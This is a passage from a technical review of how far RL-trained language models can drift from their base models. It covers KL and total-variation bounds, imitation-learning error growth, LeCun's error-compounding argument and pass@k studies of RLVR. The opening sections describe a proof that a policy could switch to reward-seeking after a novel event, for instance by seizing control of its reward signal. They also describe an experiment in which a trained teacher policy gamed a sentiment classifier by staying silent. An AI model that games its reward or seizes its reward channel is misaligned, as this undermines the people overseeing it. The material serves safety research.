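Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route. Suppose people never delete a certain file, but the base model is uncertain about this and deletes it with probability 0.005. The divergence of the people from the base model is 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A policy that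 always deletes the file has a divergence of only 5.3 nats from the base model.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the people's actions, gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power −(its length in bits), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more actions. Now let an event E happen for the first time. The proof shows that a reward-seeking policy can take over at this point with little divergence:

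1. For each program in the mixture, write a second one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, which it needs to describe E, the reward function and a target value, plus a fixed amount of connecting code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2 to the power −Δ times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
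4. When E happens, the reward-seeking programs therefore hold a share of at least 2 to the power −Δ of the total weight. Making their behaviour certain costs at most Δ bits, by the same identity as for any other plan.

If Δ were 40 bits, a policy could pursue nearly maximal reward for the rest of its existence with a total divergence of at most 28 nats. The theorem matters if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

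The policy can imitate the base model until E happens, so it keeps its whole divergence budget for afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

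Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy moves, would be worse, because even a small limit on total variation lets a policy give some probability to an action that the base model never takes. A finite KL divergence at least rules that out.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model for the teacher. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

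The researchers first tried a fixed penalty weight but couldn't find one that worked. With a small weight, the penalty was too weak to matter once the policy found a profitable strategy, and with a larger one the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a network that keeps each conversation's total divergence within a set budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few lines. After several empty lines, the base model assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing the silence added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which added divergence only once and fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation.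 With 10 nats, the policy couldn't make silence certain, but it used nearly the whole budget to make silence more common.

A limit of 10 nats on total divergence allows a policy to always show a behaviour that the base model shows in only one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even that fraction of real conversations. The policy therefore probably diverged more from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

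They then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the allowed divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though one might expect a smaller divergence per token to keep the policy closer to the base model. Once the policy had switched to silence, the extra length only added more empty replies.

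GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred those that had moved less from the base model:

| Comparison | Which did it more often judge better? | Which did it more often judge more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

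Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token. Recipes such as DAPO, which leave out the KL term, don't directly limit either one.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The policy found a simple behaviour to which the base model still gave appreciable probability, and kept to it with little added divergence. But that behaviour was silence, which is dull and not dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that high reward is not what makes silence simple, whereas the theorem relies on a link between high reward and simplicity. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and how closely trained networks resemble it is an open question.

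### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy for the penalty. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the people's behaviour assigns to it, rather than the average over all plausible explanations. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

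Suppose three equally plausible explanations give the deletion of a file probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0. An imitator that averages them deletes the file 7 percent of the time, and a policy could make deletion certain with a divergence of 2.7 nats from that imitator. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the explanations gives it. It therefore never deletes the file, and no finite limit on divergence from it allows a policy to do so. It keeps the file 80 percent of the time and asks for help the other 20 percent.

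If the true description of the people is among the plausible explanations, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues warn against substituting a small group of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

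In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to change the agent's expectations instead of its base policy. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids untested schemes because they offer little improvement and might bring a disaster.

Critics of Cohen and colleagues' proposal have objected online that it works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. They argue that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria or a won chess game, even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. One reply is that a system able to generalise from past rewards to new situations could probably generalise its model of normal behaviour too.

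Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection and say their approach could give decent superhuman performance but not the best possible. KL divergence depends only on how probable a plan is, not on whether it does good or harm. If the base model would find a particular cure once in 10²⁰ attempts and cause a particular disaster equally rarely, making either one certain requires a KL divergence of 46 nats.

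## When closeness at each step does keep the whole close

A plan made of ordinary steps is often ordinary as a whole. This is very likely if the plan is a plain sample from the base model. It also holds approximately for a policy whose total difference from the base model is small over the whole output.

### Samples that nobody selected

If the base model writes a text at its original probabilities and nobody chooses among the results, the text belongs to a class A with probability p(A). A reader who names a one-in-a-million kind of plan in advance has one chance in a million of seeing it in the next sample. The bound on randomness deficiency gives a similar limit for patterns that nobody named in advance, and both limits hold for texts of any length.

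Drawing more samples makes such a plan more likely to appear at least once. But its expected share of the samples stays at one in a million, and so does the chance that a particular user receives it.

Choosing the best of n drafts can make a plan up to n times as probable, but handing out all n drafts doesn't change its probability. Selection can also be unintentional. If users post only their strangest transcripts online, readers see the extremes of millions of samples.

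The guarantee covers only the base model's own probabilities after a given prompt, and a bizarre request can make a bizarre plan the typical answer. Temperature settings, nucleus sampling and further training all change those probabilities, so for output produced with any of them, we need to know how far the whole distribution has moved.

### Adding up total variation

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of sequences:

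TV(π, p) = the maximum of π(A) − p(A) over all sets A

The total variation distance between π and p lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.01, the probability of any plan differs by at most one percentage point between π and p. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give two other interpretations. One can run the two policies together so that they produce identical texts 99 percent of the time. And an observer who sees one text, equally likely to come from either policy, can identify its source at most 50.5 percent of the time.

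The distance between whole sequences is at most the sum of the expected distances at the steps. The proof switches from one policy to the other one step at a time:

1. Let mixture t use π for the first t steps and p for the rest. Mixture 0 is then the base model, and mixture T is the policy.
2. Mixtures t − 1 and t differ only in which policy chooses step t. The distance between them is at most the distance between the two next-step distributions at that point, averaged over the beginnings that π writes. The later steps follow the same rule in both mixtures, so they can't increase it.
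3. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first mixture to the last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbours.

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* proves the bound this way for independent steps. *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) gives the inequalities needed when each step depends on the current state, which for a language model is all the text so far.

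If the distance is 0.0001 per step, the sum over 100 steps is 0.01, which is a useful guarantee. At 0.001 per step, the sum over 10,000 steps is 10, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

Even the useful bound limits only the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. If the total variation distance is 0.01, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance under one distribution can still have a 1 percent chance under the other, which is 10,000 times as high.

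### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality gives a second bound, from the total KL divergence D in nats:

TV(π, p) ≤ √(D/2)

A total of 0.0002 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.01. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. The bound is then 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality therefore doesn't help with the budgets of 10 or 20 nats in the experiments with the silent teacher, but the limit on π(A) for a rare plan is still useful.

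When both bounds apply, Pinsker's can be much tighter. The table compares two kinds of change with the same total variation at each step. In one, a coin's chance of heads rises slightly from 0.75, and in the other, the policy occasionally uses a token that the base model never uses.

| Change at each step | Steps | Sum of step distances | Pinsker bound | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with probability 0.7501 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
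| New token with probability 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | none, D is infinite | 0.00995 |
| Heads with probability 0.751 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| New token with probability 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | none, D is infinite | 0.99995 |

After 10,000 steps, the two coins are still hard to tell apart because ordinary variation in the number of heads hides most of the difference, but the new token identifies the policy the first time it appears. So when the per-step distances add up to a large sum, the distance per step isn't enough to determine how close the wholes are.

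Price and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B with vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, using identical weights and sampling from the 20 most likely tokens. For stories of 500 tokens, the total variation distance between the two programs' outputs was 0.586. About half of it came from texts with a token that one program had kept in its top 20 and the other had excluded.

By the sum bound, the average distance per token must have been at least 0.0012. An observer who knew the exact probabilities could identify the program from one story about 79 percent of the time. The stories' plots and quality may still have been similar, since total variation covers every set of texts, including sets that no reader would care about. Although a small distance guarantees that all plans are about as likely as before, a large one doesn't show that any particular plan has become more common.

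### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. Researchers in this field were already studying how small errors build up before modern language models existed. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's next action from recorded demonstrations. Training a language model to predict the next token is a special case of behaviour cloning.

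In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a learner chooses wrongly with probability ε, on average, in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then the learner's expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the chance of leaving the expert's path, which is at most Tε. The other arises because a learner in unfamiliar situations could go wrong at every remaining step.

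With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. The average would be 4.9 mistakes if the first mistake ruined every later step, and 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence prediction problem where the number of mistakes grows with T², so the bound can't be improved in general.

Their own method, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that arise during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u might be 3, and the extra cost in the example falls to about 0.3. If one mistake can ruin the rest of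 the task, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The method also requires an expert who is available to answer.

### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the growth with T if it trains with the log-loss, the surprisal of the expert's actions. Surprisal adds up over steps, so this training fits complete demonstrations.

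Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, and a candidate model gives each of these choices a probability of 0.99. The candidate gives a 1,000-step demonstration a probability of only 0.00004. Training on the log-loss therefore strongly favours any candidate with smaller errors, and the error rate ε doesn't stay fixed as demonstrations get longer.

The proof measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance, which is twice the difference between 1 and the overlap in Kakutani's theorem, here calculated over whole sequences. If training chooses among M models and one of them matches the expert exactly, then with probability 1 − δ the squared distance after n demonstrations is at most

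2 ln(M/δ) / n

This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, T. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, it is 0.0037 whether there are 100 steps or 100,000. If the expert is also deterministic and the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward is at most about 0.015 below the expert's.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of models contains the expert.
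- The models share their parameters across steps, as language models do. If every step had its own parameters, ln M would grow with T.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum. If each step can add up to 1, the loss grows with T even for a deterministic expert.

Experts who choose at random are harder to copy, and people writing text are closer to this case. The loss then falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each step can add up to 1 to the reward, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to T².

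In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't increase the loss. But in a task where a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to the expert having to become more complex to handle longer strings.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that one of the available models matches the expert exactly. Next-token training can then choose a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about T times that of the best available model, where T is the number of tokens in a text. If the best model's squared distance is 10⁻⁶ and the texts have 10,000 tokens, the chosen model's can be around 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The paper proves that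 no training objective made of separate losses for each token can avoid a factor of this order. Other methods could avoid it, but the known general one is impractical to compute.

This later result probably fits real language models better, since no finite network is likely to represent all human writing exactly. It allows for errors that grow with length, but doesn't show how much they grow in a given model.

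Robots that choose continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, can do much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physically stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the log-loss results don't apply here because they require a kind of closeness to the expert that is infeasible with continuous actions. Tokens and chess moves are discrete, so the milder bounds apply to them.

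### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued since 2023 that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. His argument assumes that each token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^T, which is 37 percent for 100 tokens if e = 0.01.

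*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If each step has an error rate of e, the success rate for the whole task falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps. This is 69 steps when e is 1 percent, 693 when it is 0.1 percent and 6,931 when it is 0.01 percent. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

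Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems satisfy the assumptions. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

### Errors at a few tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens are easy and that errors occur mainly at a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical turns. With k key tokens, their formula is

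P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(T − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates at key tokens and at the others. If a 10,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1 percent each, and the rest are free of errors, it is correct 82 percent of the time.

LeCun's formula gives the same 82 percent if e is the average error rate over all 10,000 tokens. Concentrating the errors at a few positions therefore avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens also grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume it does, but they didn't fit their formula to data. They cite an estimate that 9 percent of tokens in natural text are key. If that share stayed constant, a 10,000-token answer would have 900 key tokens and would be correct only about once in 8,500 attempts.

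Errors can also cluster because one causes others, and this does change how many answers are error-free. If errors are independent and average one per 1,000 tokens, 37 percent of 1,000-token answers have none. If they come in bursts of ten with the same average, about 90 percent of answers have none, and the rest typically have about ten each.

### Measurements on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, however, the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

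The models also became less accurate on single turns as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated a wrong total. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. The more errors these contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly, but they too made more mistakes after a history of errors. In this setting, LeCun's formula would overestimate the chance of getting every step right if it used the error rate of the first turn.

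When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and measured the most words they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, these results would imply one uncorrected error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Only the final sum counted, so a model could correct mistakes in its reasoning without penalty. The steps were all simple and alike, unlike those of most real projects.

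Repair can keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each step and, once off track, returns with probability 0.1 at each step. After 10,000 steps, practically every run has gone off track at least once, but only about 1 percent are off track at any given moment. If the model never returned, practically all of them would be. But an agent that sends money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back, even if it notices at the next step.

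### Wrong and atypical

LeCun's argument is about correctness, and a text can be atypical of the base model without being wrong. For example, a story with no misspellings is atypical of the source that misspells one word in ten. A model trained until it can add up 2,000 numbers correctly has probably moved away from what people would write. The online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes a similar objection, that text outside the training distribution need not be incoherent or false.

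Suppose the next-step distributions of a policy and the base model are never more than e apart in total variation, whatever the text so far. The two can then be sampled jointly so that they write identical T-step texts with probability at least (1 − e)^T. LeCun's argument uses the same formula to predict failure, but for typicality it gives a lower bound on how often the policy and the base model can be made to agree.

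Repairing a mistake can make the result correct without making the steps typical. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one. The finished work may be what the base model would have produced, but the record of steps still includes opening the wrong file. The total variation distance between the agent's and the base model's distributions over complete sequences can't shrink as the sequences get longer, because ignoring later steps never makes two policies easier to tell apart. Correction can therefore keep a plan ordinary if the class A depends on the result, but not if A depends on the exact route.

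### Conditions to check

Ordinary steps are good evidence of an ordinary plan under these conditions:

1. **The total is small.** The expected step distances add up to much less than 1, or the total KL divergence is far below 2 nats. For a rare plan, the total variation must also be small compared with p(A).
2. **Nobody selected the output.** No person, search program or training process favoured it for a property that also makes the plan unusual. If someone did choose among drafts, the number of drafts matters.
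3. **Deviations don't persist.** After a slip, the policy soon returns to situations the base model would also reach, before the slip has done lasting harm. Small preferences also don't keep pushing in one direction, as they do in the review that always uses the kinder wording.

The first condition is enough on its own. An unselected sample from the base model meets it because its total is zero. If the total is large or unknown, the other two conditions make an ordinary result more plausible but don't guarantee it.

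## Testing reasoning models against the base models they came from

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what its base model would occasionally do. If it can't, a model that began by imitating human text may be unable to find plans that no person would think of. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

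### Right answers in many samples

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked problems. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one of k responses was right. If each response is right with probability s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k, which researchers call pass@k. Here the plan A is the set of responses with the right final answer, so s is p(A) for the base model and π(A) for the trained one.

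In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
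| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem in a single sample from 20 to 90 percent, and lowers its chance on another from 2 percent to 0. Its average score rises from 11 to 45 percent. But with 256 samples per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

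The base models also caught up in programming and in problems that included pictures. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. One exception is the easier MATH500 test, where the GRPO model from the table, after 150 training steps, was still slightly ahead at 256 samples, with 97.2 percent against the base model's 96.2.

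Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a listed range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model missed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before training but got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. A single sample was right 23.5 percent of the time, so correct solutions were not rare before training. In the same study, 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the paper counts part of such late gains as new reasoning ability.

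Guessing can inflate scores when a model gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them uniformly at random would solve 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 problems, out of 30, that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. They then read its responses to the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one response contained correct reasoning.

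### Longer training

ProRL, a recipe by Nvidia researchers for unusually long training, became the main counterexample. It includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites it as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities on puzzles where the starting model does badly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which covers prolonged training from the same starting model, reports gains of 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent in logic puzzles. We can't tell from average gains like these whether the starting model could have found the same answers with more attempts.

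*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 16,384 samples per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in six kinds of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Largest number of samples | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
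| Dice | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |

The dice puzzles show how much the number of samples matters. After 1,024 samples, the starting model had solved 48 percent of them and ProRL had solved all of them, so an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that ProRL could solve problems its starting model couldn't. By 8,192 samples the difference had disappeared. On boxnet, ProRL kept its lead to the end, although the starting model's score was still rising.

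On a separate collection of about 3,400 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved. The limit was 8,192 samples per question for mathematics and 2,048 for the rest. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for every model they tested, including two with 14 billion parameters, although the differences for those two were small.

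Some of the 48 gains, and some of the losses, are probably due to chance. If both models solve a question with probability 1/8,192 per sample, there is a 23 percent chance that only the trained model solves it within 8,192 samples, and the same chance that only the base model does. Chance should produce gains and losses in equal numbers, so it doesn't explain why losses were more than three times as common.

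Better formatting can also be mistaken for new ability. The starting model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checking program rejected, while ProRL had learned the required form from training on such puzzles. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and accepted more formats before comparing the models. They suggest that some of the remaining gains could come from more reliable formatting.

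ProRL's starting model had already learned from reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The comparison therefore measures how far ProRL moved from a model that imitates another reasoning model, not how far either model has moved from human writing.

*RL Grokking Recipe* tried to create a cleaner test with artificial families of problems that require strategies unlike those in the training data. Trained in stages, the model learned to solve one family completely. This shows that reinforcement learning can make a model always use a procedure it didn't reliably have before. The result doesn't show whether the base model's chance of using the procedure was one in a thousand or one in 10²⁰.

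### Why training loses solutions

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 is compatible with real gains. Training programs commonly sample eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is right, s is probably around 1/8, and the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already favours.

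When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the improvement came early. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its average on two harder tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one sample but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent with 256. After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 samples, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved.

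They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong. With no correct answer to reinforce, this training could only make those wrong answers less likely. It raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder tests. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent.

The improvement on AIME 2025 was three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the refined method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Zero successes in 256 samples shows only that s is probably below about 1.2 percent, so correct solutions to the newly solved problems need not have been especially rare under the base model. Chen and colleagues tested only models of around 7 billion parameters and don't know whether the result holds for larger ones.

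*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being correct, there is a 92 percent chance that all eight are wrong, and training can settle on a mistaken approach before the model produces a correct one.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised training on written solutions maintained or increased the number of problems the model solved within 256 samples on all six tests, while reinforcement learning with DAPO reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples they tried. A student model can therefore learn solutions from a teacher that it would rarely sample on its own, although the teacher could already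 produce them.

### The likelihood of trained outputs

Yue and colleagues also calculated how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, because counting right answers doesn't show whether some responses reached the answer by a very strange route. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model and measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses mostly had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The researchers concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses.

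Two problems are a small sample, but Karan and Du found a similar pattern across all of MATH500. They averaged each response's log-likelihood over its length. Responses from the GRPO model clustered at the highest likelihoods under the base model, while those from power sampling were nearly as likely but more spread out.

These responses are highly likely under the base model, but they may be too likely to be typical of it, like the run of all heads. Testing this would require comparing surprisal with entropy for each response. Karan and Du found that the base model was unusually certain along the GRPO responses, so we should expect lower surprisal there.

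The more important problem is that perplexity averages surprisal over all tokens. Suppose a 5,000-token proof depends on 20 ideas, each with a probability of 0.1 under the base model when it is needed. Suppose also that no other combination of ideas works, and that the remaining tokens average 0.2 nats of surprisal however the proof is worded. The whole proof has a perplexity of 1.23, compared with 1.22 if the 20 tokens that introduce the ideas were as predictable as the rest. But the base model has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of choosing all 20 ideas.

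If training also made the writing slightly more conventional, so that the other tokens averaged 0.19 nats, the proof's perplexity would fall to just under 1.22. The proof would then appear in a histogram as more likely than ordinary text from the base model, and all of its ideas would be familiar.

Wu and colleagues' measurements show how little a per-token average can reveal about a whole solution. They calculated the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on olympiad problems under ProRL's starting model. It was 1.51 on problems only the starting model solved and 1.65 on problems only ProRL solved. The difference is 0.09 nats per token, or about 89 nats over 1,000 tokens. These were different problems, so the 89 nats don't measure how much rarer one kind of solution was. But the starting model could predict most words of this reasoning fairly well, even on problems it never solved.

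### More uncertain tokens and fewer answers

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model that is less certain of its next token gives more varied answers. They sampled 32 responses per question on five mathematics tests and measured the entropy of the next token and of the final answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy per token | Entropy of final answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL's starting model | 54.5% | 0.44 nats | 1.30 nats | 10,422 tokens |
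| ProRL | 65.4% | 0.52 nats | 0.66 nats | 6,479 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0% | 0.18 nats | 1.61 nats | 1,426 tokens |
| The same model after DAPO | 61.3% | 0.29 nats | 0.61 nats | 4,989 tokens |

In both pairs, training raised the entropy of individual tokens but made the final answers less varied. In the other three trained models, entropy fell for both tokens and answers. Entropy per token is therefore a poor guide to the variety of answers.

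The entropy of final answers is also a poor measure of how varied a model's plans are. It tends to fall when the model gets more questions right, because correct responses to a mathematics problem all end with the same answer. A model could solve a problem in a hundred different ways and still have an answer entropy of zero.

The variety of complete responses also depends on their length, so a rough estimate of a whole response's entropy is the average entropy per token multiplied by the average length. By this measure, ProRL reduced the entropy of a whole response from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats, while DAPO raised it from about 260 to 1,450. Much of this entropy may come from different wordings of the same argument, so the total doesn't measure how many distinct plans a model has.

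### Small changes at a few tokens

In *Sparse but Critical*, training barely changed the next-token distribution at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, 5 percent of tokens accounted for half of the total change in token log-probability. The base model's uncertainty predicted the size of the change almost perfectly in rank order. That measurement doesn't cover agents that use tools over many turns.

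To find out whether these few positions matter, *Sparse but Critical* describes an experiment that mixes two models:

1. Let the base model write a response, and compare its next-token distribution with the trained model's at each position.
2. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, let the trained model choose the token.
3. Return to the base model for the following tokens, until the next large difference.

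On AIME 2024, the base model got about 8 percent of problems right. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, or 3.9 percent, with the SimpleRL model's choices raised its accuracy above 25 percent, which matched SimpleRL. Matching the stronger DAPO model, at 44 percent, took 280 replacements, or 7.8 percent. In the reverse experiment, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's responses was enough to bring accuracy back down to the base model's level. Many of those tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

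At positions with large changes, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80 percent for DAPO. The Qwen team behind the study concludes that training steers the model towards reasoning the base model could already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a model's activations, which showed no new way of representing arithmetic errors after training.

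The number of changed tokens doesn't determine how rare the resulting plan was. If each of the 38 tokens had a probability of 0.3 under the base model, the chance of making exactly those choices would be about 10⁻²⁰, and for 280 tokens it would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. But many other sets of choices may lead to an equally good solution. The base model solves some of the same problems unaided, so correct solutions to those can't be that rare. On a problem with only one workable route, however, a few dozen ordinary choices could make a plan that the base model would practically never produce.

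### Plans too rare to count

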